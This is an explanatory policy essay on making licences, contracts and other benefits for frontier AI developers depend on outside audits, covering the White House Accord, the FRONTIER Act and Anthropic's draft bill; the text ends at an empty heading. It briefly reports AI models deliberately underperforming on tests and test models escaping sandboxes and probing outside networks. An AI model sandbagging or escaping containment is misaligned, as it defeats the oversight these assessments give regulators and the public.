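# External Assessment of Frontier AI Developers as a Condition of Funding or Licensing

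## Making money or permission depend on an outside assessment

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. American examples include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. An external assessment is a judgement of such a company's models or practices by people who neither work for it nor answer to it. A government could require such assessments and make benefits depend on the outcome, such as the right to release a model, public money, or protection from lawsuits. Other fields have used similar arrangements for decades. A drug maker may not sell a new medicine in the United States until a regulator has approved it, and English universities receive part of their public research money based on the grades that expert panels give their work in the Research Excellence Framework (REF).

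Outside assessment of frontier AI developed largely without funding or permission depending on it. Companies invited testers in on privately agreed terms and kept much of the control over what the testers examined, when they examined it, and how much of their findings became public.

### Developers, evaluations and audits

Because the frontier moves, any definition of it needs a rule for deciding who is on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. An unchanged model can therefore leave the frontier as rivals improve. The paper also treats as a developer any company that significantly extends the capabilities of an existing frontier model, but not firms that only build products on other companies' models. (The paper is a proposal for outside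 auditing, and some of its contributors work for organisations that already assess AI systems.) Legislators usually prefer to define the frontier by training compute, the amount of calculation used to make the model, and by the company's revenue. Officials can establish both before anyone tests the model, though neither tracks danger as closely as capability does.

People use "evaluation", "audit", "certification" and "licensing" loosely, and the differences matter here. Take a developer that claims its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. An evaluation is a test of what the model can do or tends to do: specialists put dangerous questions to it, try to talk it past its safeguards, and record how far they get. An audit is a check of the company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Auditors in this case would want the records of the company's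 own tests. They would ask whether the version that staff tested was the version that customers received, whether any failures dropped out of the published summary, and who decided that the results were good enough. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, so that it also covers the measurement of organisations.)

A certificate is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or company meets a standard. The state need not be involved. Manufacturers will pay for a certificate if enough buyers avoid goods without one, as they do with Underwriters Laboratories, an independent organisation that tests consumer products. A licence is permission from the state, without which it is illegal to train, release or use a model. A regulator might grant a licence based on a certificate, which would rest on an audit that drew on evaluations, but each can exist without the others.

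At the end of 2025, evaluation was by far the most common of these in AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators then had only black-box access, so they could send a model inputs and read its outputs, as an ordinary customer can. They usually examined a model once, although the company might change it soon afterwards, and few looked at how the company made decisions about safety. But the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, had tested models before release and in some cases had seen internal documents. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first true audits in the field and place it at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose.

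### The four parts of a condition

A condition is the rule that makes a licence, payment or other benefit depend on the result of an assessment. It has four parts:

1. an assessor, which means a named body or a rule for choosing one;
2. a standard, with which the assessor compares the model or the company;
3. a result, in a form definite enough to act on, such as a pass, a grade or a list of unresolved failures;
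4. a consequence that follows from the result and changes what the developer may do, what it receives, or what it can be sued for.

A decision about funding or licensing can follow the assessment loosely or strictly. If a minister can read the assessor's report and then do as he likes, the assessment is advice. A statute that suspends a developer's licence whenever the assessor finds a certain kind of failure ties the decision to the assessment as tightly as law can. Many workable rules would fall between these two, such as one that lets an official depart from the assessor's finding only with published reasons.

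The definition also excludes a mandatory audit whose only legal consequence is a fine for skipping it, although this closely resembles a condition. Suppose a law orders every frontier developer to undergo a yearly audit and fines those that refuse. A developer whose auditor found its safeguards worthless would still have complied with the law and would owe nothing.

### The White House Accord

The clearest recent example of outside assessment with no funding or licence depending on it is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.) President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The signing followed what Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described as the most alarming run of AI safety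 failures yet. A precedent was the set of voluntary safety commitments that President Biden negotiated with a similar group of companies in 2023.

The signatories promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of whether it does. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

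Of the four parts of a condition, the Accord is weak even on those that come before the consequence. Each company finds its own assessor. The National Law Review points out that the text sets no qualifications for auditors and no test of their independence, and gives the government no part in selecting or approving them. The standard is weaker still. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording, which has the auditor judge whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with weak controls that worked as designed could therefore receive a clean report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document prescribes no single testing method; the companies are to meet regularly and settle standards among themselves. The result goes to the board committee,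 and nobody has to publish it.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but according to the National Law Review, it creates no penalties, supervising agency or government certificate. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that joint meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between developers to slow the pace of AI.

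The administration has since set deadlines for some of the promises. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January. CNA mentions no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Oddly, the companies may hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are in place.

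The Accord still has some value. Six large companies have now publicly accepted that management should not be the only judge of its own safeguards, and the text leaves open the possibility that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The signatories and the White House disagree about whether the Accord is enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as sufficient, according to Basu. Some states have already legislated. Crowell & Moring mention safety audits in Illinois and a Californian process for validating AI auditors.

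Congress could turn the Accord into a condition with one sentence, providing, say, that federal agencies may buy only from developers whose auditor reports no unresolved failure. But every part that the signatories left vague would then matter more. With contracts at stake, a company would have a strong reason to pick a lenient auditor and to define its controls modestly, and the government would need to know what counts as a failure and who decides that one is resolved.

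### Permission, money and legal protection

Governments use, or reformers propose, three kinds of consequence for failing an assessment. The strongest is being denied permission to train, release or keep offering a model. This applies to every company in the jurisdiction, including those that want nothing from the state. It also makes mistakes more serious, because a wrong finding can keep a useful product off the market or allow a dangerous one onto it. Proposals for licensing AI borrow from drug approval and aviation, where the rules came in stages, often after deaths. The United States did not require medicines to be approved before sale until after a drug called sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937.

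Conditions on funding are gentler than conditions on permission, and easier to adjust. A government can pay more for a better grade, as England does with university research, or refuse to buy from companies that have not passed an assessment. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest requirements for systems that will be used in health care and defence. But these conditions influence only developers that need what the government offers. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the week of the Accord, and a company in that position is unlikely to reorganise its safety work for a research grant. It might do so for a large defence contract, or for the standing that comes with one.

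The third consequence is legal protection. A developer that passes would gain a defence, or at least a presumption in its favour, if someone later sued over harm its model caused. Courts have not yet settled what reasonable care means for frontier AI, and a recognised audit would let a company document its care before anything went wrong. This protection does little where developers face little liability to begin with. If the assessor wrongly passes a company, people harmed by its model may lose a claim they would otherwise have had.

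### The argument for a condition

The case for attaching any of these consequences to an assessment rests on five premises:

1. Outsiders cannot check a developer's safety claims from public information.
2. Assessors with enough access could check them.
3. Findings without consequences change too little.
4. Consequences improve developers' conduct and not only the measured result.
5. Governments would impose the consequence when, and only when, the findings call for it.

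If all five hold, making funding or licensing conditional on an outside assessment would make developers behave more safely than voluntary assessment does. The gain may not be worth the price, because audits cost more when auditors take less on trust.

Premise 1 is the reason for wanting outside assessors. Published test results rarely include the exact test conditions, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Better publication would not solve the whole problem, because some models never leave the company that made them, and developers hold back details of chemical and biological threats that could help an attacker. Still, companies could publish far more than they do, and nobody knows how much of the problem would remain if the law required them to.

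There is some direct evidence for premise 2. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes, testing models before release, identified safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is evidence that outsiders can find problems, but it doesn't show that they can vouch for a model's safety. The main doubt is whether the science is good enough, even with full access. A capable model might deliberately underperform in tests, and Brundage and colleagues consider their two highest levels of assurance unachievable for now.

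Premise 3 starts from commercial pressure. Developers race one another to release, and their safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early. A careless company can also make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. The premise justifies state action only if private consequences are too weak to correct this. Customers, insurers and investors might favour audited companies without government prompting, and Brundage and colleagues place considerable hope in this. The government tests that support premise 2 count against premise 3, because the arrangement was voluntary and the developers still corrected the problems found.

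If premise 4 is false, a condition improves scores and nothing else. The worry is that developers would learn to game the assessment, satisfying the assessor with less effort than it would take to make their models safe. Universities have long experience of this under research assessment. Financial auditing is far more mature, yet it still struggles with auditors who follow the procedure and miss the underlying problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company which expects an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier, which is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture.

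Premise 5, which concerns the government's own conduct, can fail in two ways. Officials may ignore a bad finding, or never receive one because they have left the checking to the company. Brundage and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX disasters to excessive self-certification and deference to the manufacturer. Officials may also act without a finding to support them. Basu describes a president who treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and whose movement has vilified Amodei. Such a government might spare a developer it needs and punish one it dislikes, whatever the assessors had found.

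## Licences that an assessment can grant, renew or withdraw

A government has the most freedom to spare a developer it needs, or punish one it dislikes, when developers cannot work without its permission. How much freedom it has depends on what requires a licence. A regulator could license the company itself, each training run, each release, the company's internal use of models, or the computing facilities used for this work.

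### What each kind of licence catches

A company licence would resemble a bank's. Assessors would look at the developer's security, test procedures, staff and record, and the regulator would renew the licence as long as these stayed good enough. The licence would cover models that the company never sells, and it would give assessors a reason to ask how managers make decisions. But a well-run company can still train a dangerous model, and a yearly renewal would not lead anyone to examine that model before customers had it. Officials would also hesitate to withdraw a licence, because doing so would take every product off the market for a fault in one.

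A training licence comes earliest, before there is a model to steal, leak or test. The regulator therefore has to judge a plan, and developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a larger training run will produce. In practice, the regulator would base its decision on the company's security, the tests it intends to run during training, and what it commits to do if certain abilities appear. Such a licence does not cover models below the threshold or account for gains after training, when the developer connects the model to new tools or gives it more time to reason.

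A release licence is the type of licence most like drug approval. The assessor can test a finished model with its safeguards in place, and the regulator's decision applies to a specific product. But the licence doesn't cover the months before release, and a developer that expects a slow or hostile review has a reason to keep its best model in-house for longer.

Licensing internal use would fill that gap, but a regulator would have to decide when testing ends and use begins. This is hard because engineers run unfinished models every day to find out what the models can do. Use could perhaps begin at the point where a model can change the company's own code or systems without a person approving each step.

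Computing facilities are the easiest to find, because they need buildings, chips and a lot of electricity. Their owners could check who their customers are and report large orders. But developers can still train a dangerous model in a data centre that meets every licence condition, so a facility licence mainly helps a regulator to enforce the other kinds of licence.

### A model that never leaves the company

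A developer could train a model that writes software better than its engineers do and, without ever releasing it, use thousands of copies to develop the next one. A release licence would never apply, yet someone could steal the model, or it could act outside its instructions. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists, among the industry's recent safety lapses, test models that escaped their sandboxes (closed test environments) and probed outside networks. Those models were still in testing, so a rule that took effect at release would have come too late.

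A training licence would apply to this model only once, when the regulator approved the run. The regulator would have no decision to make after that unless the licence set conditions on later use. Facility records would show heavy computing, but from the outside, internal research can look much like ordinary service to customers. The remaining options are a company licence with reporting duties or a licence for internal use. Both depend on assessors who can see inside the company, because no customer will notice if something is wrong.

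### A model whose weights anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, copies sit on machines around the world. A regulator that later withdraws the licence can stop the developer from distributing more copies but can do little about the existing ones. Users can also retrain their copies to remove safeguards.

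A licensing decision about an open-weight model has little value unless it comes before the weights are published. The assessor would have to consider both how the model behaves when tested and what a determined user could modify it to do. A regulator could treat publishing the weights as a separate step from offering the model on the company's own servers, and require a period of hosted service first, during which the developer could still switch the model off. Researchers and small firms that rely on open weights would have to wait longer for them. But officials can reverse a refusal a month later if it proves mistaken, which they cannot do with an approval once the weights are public. However a national licence is drafted, people can still download weights that a foreign company has published abroad.

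### From prior approval to emergency powers

The modern proposals date from 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called industry self-regulation an important first step but argued that governments would have to intervene. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option. OpenAI, itself a developer, openly advocated licences for powerful models that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which also describes how far American politics has since moved away from the idea.

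ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is one of the fullest American licensing schemes. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, and it proposes three licences:

- a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, for which the developer submits a plan for managing risks, including how it would shut the system down;
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would have to track their hardware and identify their customers;
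- an application licence for companies that build on a licensed model, which would declare the purpose and the sector, with automatic approval where the application closely resembles one already licensed.

A facility running at exactly 10¹⁷ operations per second would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10²⁵ operations. So nobody could train a covered model quickly in a single unlicensed facility, though someone might spread the run over many. The threshold is low enough to cover many facilities, since 10¹⁷ is roughly the peak output of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips. ControlAI would also prohibit some systems regardless of any assessment, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI.

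Other proposals would first halt development. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted, but bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

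The two leading American drafts of 2026, the FRONTIER Act and a bill written by Anthropic, abandon prior approval. Developers could train and release models without permission, and the government could intervene if a danger became grave enough. Under licensing, a developer has to show that its model is safe enough and wait for the regulator's decision. The drafts would shift the burden of proof to officials, who would have to show that a model is dangerous, and it would stay in use while they gathered the evidence.

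### Control without a published standard: the summer of 2026

Washington restricted a frontier release in 2026 without any licensing law. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It set up federal reviews of new frontier models, which Mollenkamp, reporting for CQ-Roll Call, describes as voluntary, and one of its clauses disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later the government placed two of Anthropic's models under export controls. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the White House ordered the company to suspend access for foreign users, and Anthropic cut off everyone to avoid the risk of breaching the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, by the dates from Anthropic in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

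The restriction, its dates and the loss of access are on record, but the claim that they amount to a licensing system is commentators' inference. For nearly three weeks Anthropic could not offer the models as it wished, the same effect as a suspended licence. But the government had published no standard that the models failed on 12 June or met on 30 June, and of the four parts of a condition, only the consequence was public.

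The evidence is weaker for the rest of the summer. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, but that alone is weak evidence of government control, because a company might do this either while waiting for official permission or out of its own caution. In August the administration had a framework but did not publish it. Officials can apply an unpublished framework, but developers cannot prepare for it properly, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat every company the same.

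### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June that its sponsors later split into 11 bills.

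The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times ControlAI's threshold. The Act places more duties on larger developers. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

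One provision of the bill sets a registration requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives no one the power to reject it because a model is unsafe.

Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would report whether the company had substantially complied, describe any material departures from the framework, and examine internal controls. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Attorney General could use a bad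 audit as evidence that a developer broke its own framework, which carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, but the audit would not itself stop a model.

Very large developers face a second, stricter assessment, at least every six months, by an "independent verification organisation". This organisation judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, whereas the yearly auditor checks only whether the developer kept its promises. The bill requires the organisation, rather than the developer, to hold a licence. Commerce could revoke that licence if, for instance, models the organisation had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded.

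If the assessor finds that a model's safeguards are inadequate but that no catastrophe is imminent, it recommends corrections. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The penalties in this part of the bill apply to companies that refuse access, skip a report or misstate the facts, but not to a company merely because its safeguards remain inadequate. Commerce would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those might fill the gap. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more ways of making companies fix weaknesses early.

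If the assessor does find an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can also act without a referral. The process runs as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order suspending or restricting the model. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time.
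2. The order takes effect as soon as officials serve it, and lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide.
3. A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it only after a fresh finding on the facts as they then stand.
4. The company may challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Until there is one, courts may hear only constitutional claims.

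A company that disobeys an order risks a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks up to ten years in prison.

The bill handles models used only internally fairly well. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a developer would not have to file a release report on a model that it kept to itself. But large developers would have to send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The six-monthly assessments would also cover internal use, and an emergency order could stop it.

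A power that can be used only after a model is released is weak when the developer publishes the weights. A developer that decides to release a model's weights would need a new risk assessment, but it could do the assessment itself and publish the report on the same day as the weights. An emergency order would extend to altered versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, to later models trained largely on its outputs. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. An unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights would not obviously fall into any of these groups.

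The bill would not license developers, and it would also stop states from doing so. Among other things, it would bar states from requiring a developer to obtain certification or other approval, on grounds of catastrophic risk, before training or releasing a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of state law the bill is meant to address.

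This may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill. The new version would displace only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will control both houses of the next one.

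### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's alternative, a draft bill, would require the Commerce Department to get a judge's approval before suspending a model. Politico obtained the draft in October, and the company confirmed that it was circulating it. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. Registered outside evaluators would report any such risk to Commerce within 72 hours, and Commerce could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The draft would bar every other department,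 agency and officer from suspending a model.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same figures |
| Source of harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without meaningful oversight; loss of control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
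| When a court is involved | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | Before any suspension |

A company spokesperson said that the bill represents the proposals in Anthropic's framework of June, but the bill appears to be narrower. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) gave legislators several options. Under one, an agency could seek remedies if the developer had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The possible remedies included a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem, which would make deployment conditional on a proper assessment. According to Politico, the draft bill allows a halt only for imminent danger, so a developer that withheld information from its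 evaluator might pay a penalty but could keep releasing models.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. Proving that a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened is both foreseeable and imminent will probably be a bigger obstacle than having to go to court, since judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours. If a judge demands strong proof, it may not be available until the harm has begun.

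### Five objections

Licences can protect the companies that already hold them. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, assessors and delay over billions of dollars in revenue, while a start-up has to pay before it has sold anything. Incumbents also help to write the rules, as OpenAI's support for licensing and Anthropic's draft show. The usual reply is to exempt small firms. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that pass 10²⁵ training operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. No start-up in the ordinary sense would reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The objection is therefore weak against these two schemes but much stronger against ControlAI's, which has no revenue test and would require even companies that merely build on a model to apply for permission. But exemptions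 can miss dangerous models. Anthropic expects that the computing power needed to train one may fall over time, and under the FRONTIER Act officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Recent events give grounds for the fear of political abuse. In February 2026 the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Raul (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, argues that the government was punishing Anthropic for its views and trying to drive away every federal agency and contractor. Raul signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and the government's position was that it should be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose. Even so, officials in such a dispute could have done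 the company serious harm if they had also controlled a licensing office.

Drafters have proposed several safeguards. ControlAI proposes a commission divided roughly evenly between the political parties, with staggered terms. Anthropic's framework suggests that the agency should act only on listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk, and should hold equally capable models to the same standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and state what would end the order. But the Secretary is a member of the president's cabinet, appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security, and may overrule that official's advice. The Act also makes its emergency procedure the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule would not cover an official who gives another reason, such as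 a supply-chain risk. Politico's summary of Anthropic's draft suggests a broader prohibition. Anthropic has an obvious interest in one, since it lost access to its own models in June.

None of these safeguards addresses favouritism. Under both bills the government may act on an assessor's warning but does not have to, so a Secretary who takes no action against a dangerous model because the company is useful breaks no rule. Requiring the government to publish its reasons for declining to act would be a modest remedy, but neither bill is known to include such a requirement.

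Weak legal authority is a problem mainly when governments improvise. The Institute for Law & AI considers the powers used against frontier models in 2026 potentially questionable, because they were not designed for such systems and the company had no due process, and it wants legislation as soon as possible. A statute would answer most of this objection but would not prevent constitutional challenges, which the FRONTIER Act expressly leaves open to the courts.

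Delay is a serious drawback of prior approval. A model that could help doctors or programmers goes unused during the review, and a competitor abroad may not wait. A legislature can shorten the delay with a deadline after which approval is automatic if the regulator hasn't responded, or with quick approval for models that differ little from earlier ones. Automatic approval is a bad rule for published weights, for the reason already given. The emergency-power bills don't hold up releases, but their oversight starts late. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce has 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors, and very large developers then have up to a year after it licenses the first suitable one, so the deeper assessments might start a year and a half after enactment.

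The most damaging objection is that nobody has written standards clear enough to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an OpenAI proposal, which explained how it would displace state law in far more detail than it described the measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. Its assessors must decide whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Drug regulators make comparisons of that sort, but they have evidence from clinical trials, and they do not have to weigh benefits such as cheaper software against a small chance of a pandemic. Taken literally, the test also lets a developer run a greater risk as its model becomes more useful.

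Even the meaning of "imminent" is uncertain. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, this covers any such risk that exists today. A court might well require something closer to the ordinary meaning, but until then a hostile Secretary could read the power broadly and a friendly one narrowly. Fathom defends leaving the testing method out of the statute on the grounds that methods will change. That is a good reason to let regulators and assessors set test procedures, but not to leave the level of acceptable risk so open.

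### Refusal, suspension, conditions and fines

A regulator whose only penalty is severe will either overuse it or leave most failures unpunished. Developers also may not believe a threat to withdraw a licence. Refusing a licence is the only response that works for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish. Refusal requires a system of prior approval, so neither federal bill ordinarily provides for it. Its harm is also easy to overlook, because people who would have benefited from the model never find out what they missed.

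Suspension suits a hosted or internal model, which the developer can still turn off. By the time a licence is suspended, however, hospitals, businesses and other developers may depend on the model. The June controls cut off American customers even though the order concerned foreign users. Where it is safe to do so, naming the affected uses and giving customers time to switch would make a suspension less harmful.

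Conditions are more precise. A regulator could permit a model for ordinary work but restrict help with virology to vetted laboratories, or allow internal use only if a person approves changes to critical systems. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary tailor emergency orders in this way, by user, purpose, means of access or whether particular safeguards are in place. The same flexibility would be more useful before a catastrophe is imminent. The drawback is that someone has to check that the laboratories are real and that people review changes properly before approving them.

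Fines suit late reports, obstruction of assessors and false statements, for which shutting down a model would be disproportionate. At the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum of $1 million a day, a single continuing violation costs $365 million a year. That is about 11% of average yearly AI spending for a developer at the bottom of the very large tier. A developer that spends ten times as much would pay about 1%, and might choose to do so and continue the violation. Anthropic's framework would instead raise penalties with global revenue and with repeated violations. Even fines set this way come too late if a model has already helped someone build a weapon, so fines cannot replace the power to stop a model.

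## Public money, contracts and legal protection as the condition

A government that does not license AI developers can still make assessment a condition of benefits such as contracts, land or protection from lawsuits. But a developer that does not want the benefit can decline the assessment.

### What governments can withhold

| Benefit | Who controls it | Who needs it most | Link to an outside assessment |
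|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Science agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation | Universities, non-profits and small laboratories | Reviewers usually judge the proposed research, not the safety of the applicant's models |
| Time on public computers | Science and energy agencies | Universities and small laboratories | The same as for grants |
| Contracts | Government departments, as buyers | Start-ups that want a first large customer, and companies with a big public-sector business | Cybersecurity certification for US defence contractors, whose outside checks the Pentagon suspended in July 2026 |
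| Land and power for data centres | Departments that own land; utilities and grid operators | Companies that build the largest data centres | A US order of January 2025 tied leases to model evaluations; a new president revoked it six months later |
| Loan guarantees | Finance and industry ministries | Companies that build with borrowed money | None in the US order of July 2025 that proposes them |
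| Protection from lawsuits | Legislatures, and then courts | Rich developers with many users | In California, an audit can count as evidence |

England already ties research money to an assessment through QR funding, the yearly grant it calculates from REF grades. Universities depend on public money, but few if any train frontier models. A frontier developer can pay its own researchers and rent or build its own computers.

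### A grant beside a market leader's revenue

Suppose a market leader earns $20 billion a year and a small laboratory has a budget of $20 million a year. The government offers either of them a $10 million grant or a $200 million contract if it passes an assessment. These are round, assumed figures. Published revenue figures for the leading developers are mostly unaudited, and some recent ones are well above $20 billion.

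| | Share of the market leader's revenue | Share of the small laboratory's budget |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million grant | 0.05% | 50% |
| $200 million contract | 1% | 1,000% |

The market leader earns as much as the grant in less than four and a half hours. The small laboratory could use the money to double its safety team or avoid closing. A university department would be in much the same position.

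The market leader also has more to lose from a slow assessment. If it expects a new model to raise its revenue by 5%, or $1 billion a year, each day's delay costs about $2.7 million. The grant would cover less than four days of delay, and the contract about 73. So a grant will not persuade a market leader to wait for a serious review, but a large contract might.

Government contracts can also affect developers that never sell to the government directly, because a defence contractor often has to pass the government's requirements on to its own suppliers. But a developer may refuse the terms. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work in the dispute over how the military could use its models, and a developer might also give up a contract over an assessment it considers unreasonable.

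### Federal land for data centres

Land with enough electricity is harder to buy quickly than researchers' time. President Biden tried to use this scarcity in Executive Order 14141, signed on 14 January 2025 and published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The order told the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites on their land, if possible, and lease them for frontier AI data centres. It aimed to have permits ready by the end of 2025 and the centres at full capacity by the end of 2027. It offered companies space and speed rather than a subsidy, since they would pay market value for the land and bear the other costs, including enough new clean power to match their use.

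Three of the ten lease terms dealt with security or assessment:

- The company would have to follow government-selected security standards, which would cover the protection of model weights.
- It would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to help it evaluate models developed, run or stored at the site.
- It would work with the government, where appropriate, on recurring assessments of what models developed there meant for national security.

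The order came close to making assessment a condition, since it named an assessor and offered a real benefit. The lease terms required developers to cooperate with the institute, but they set no standard for the models and no consequence for a bad evaluation, so a developer could keep its lease whatever the institute found. Whether a model was evaluated also depended on where it was. A company could have trained its most worrying model in a private data centre and used the federal site for something else.

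A stricter lease could let the government suspend operations until the company fixed a serious problem. Once the company had spent billions on the building, it would have a strong reason to comply. For the same reason, it would want a precise list of the grounds for suspension before it began to build, and nobody has a good standard for writing that list.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, 190 days after Biden signed it. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), directs the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large data-centre projects, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The order also makes federal land available. Companies could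 now hope for more from the government than under Biden's order, and none of it depends on an evaluation of any model.

### Contracts as a condition

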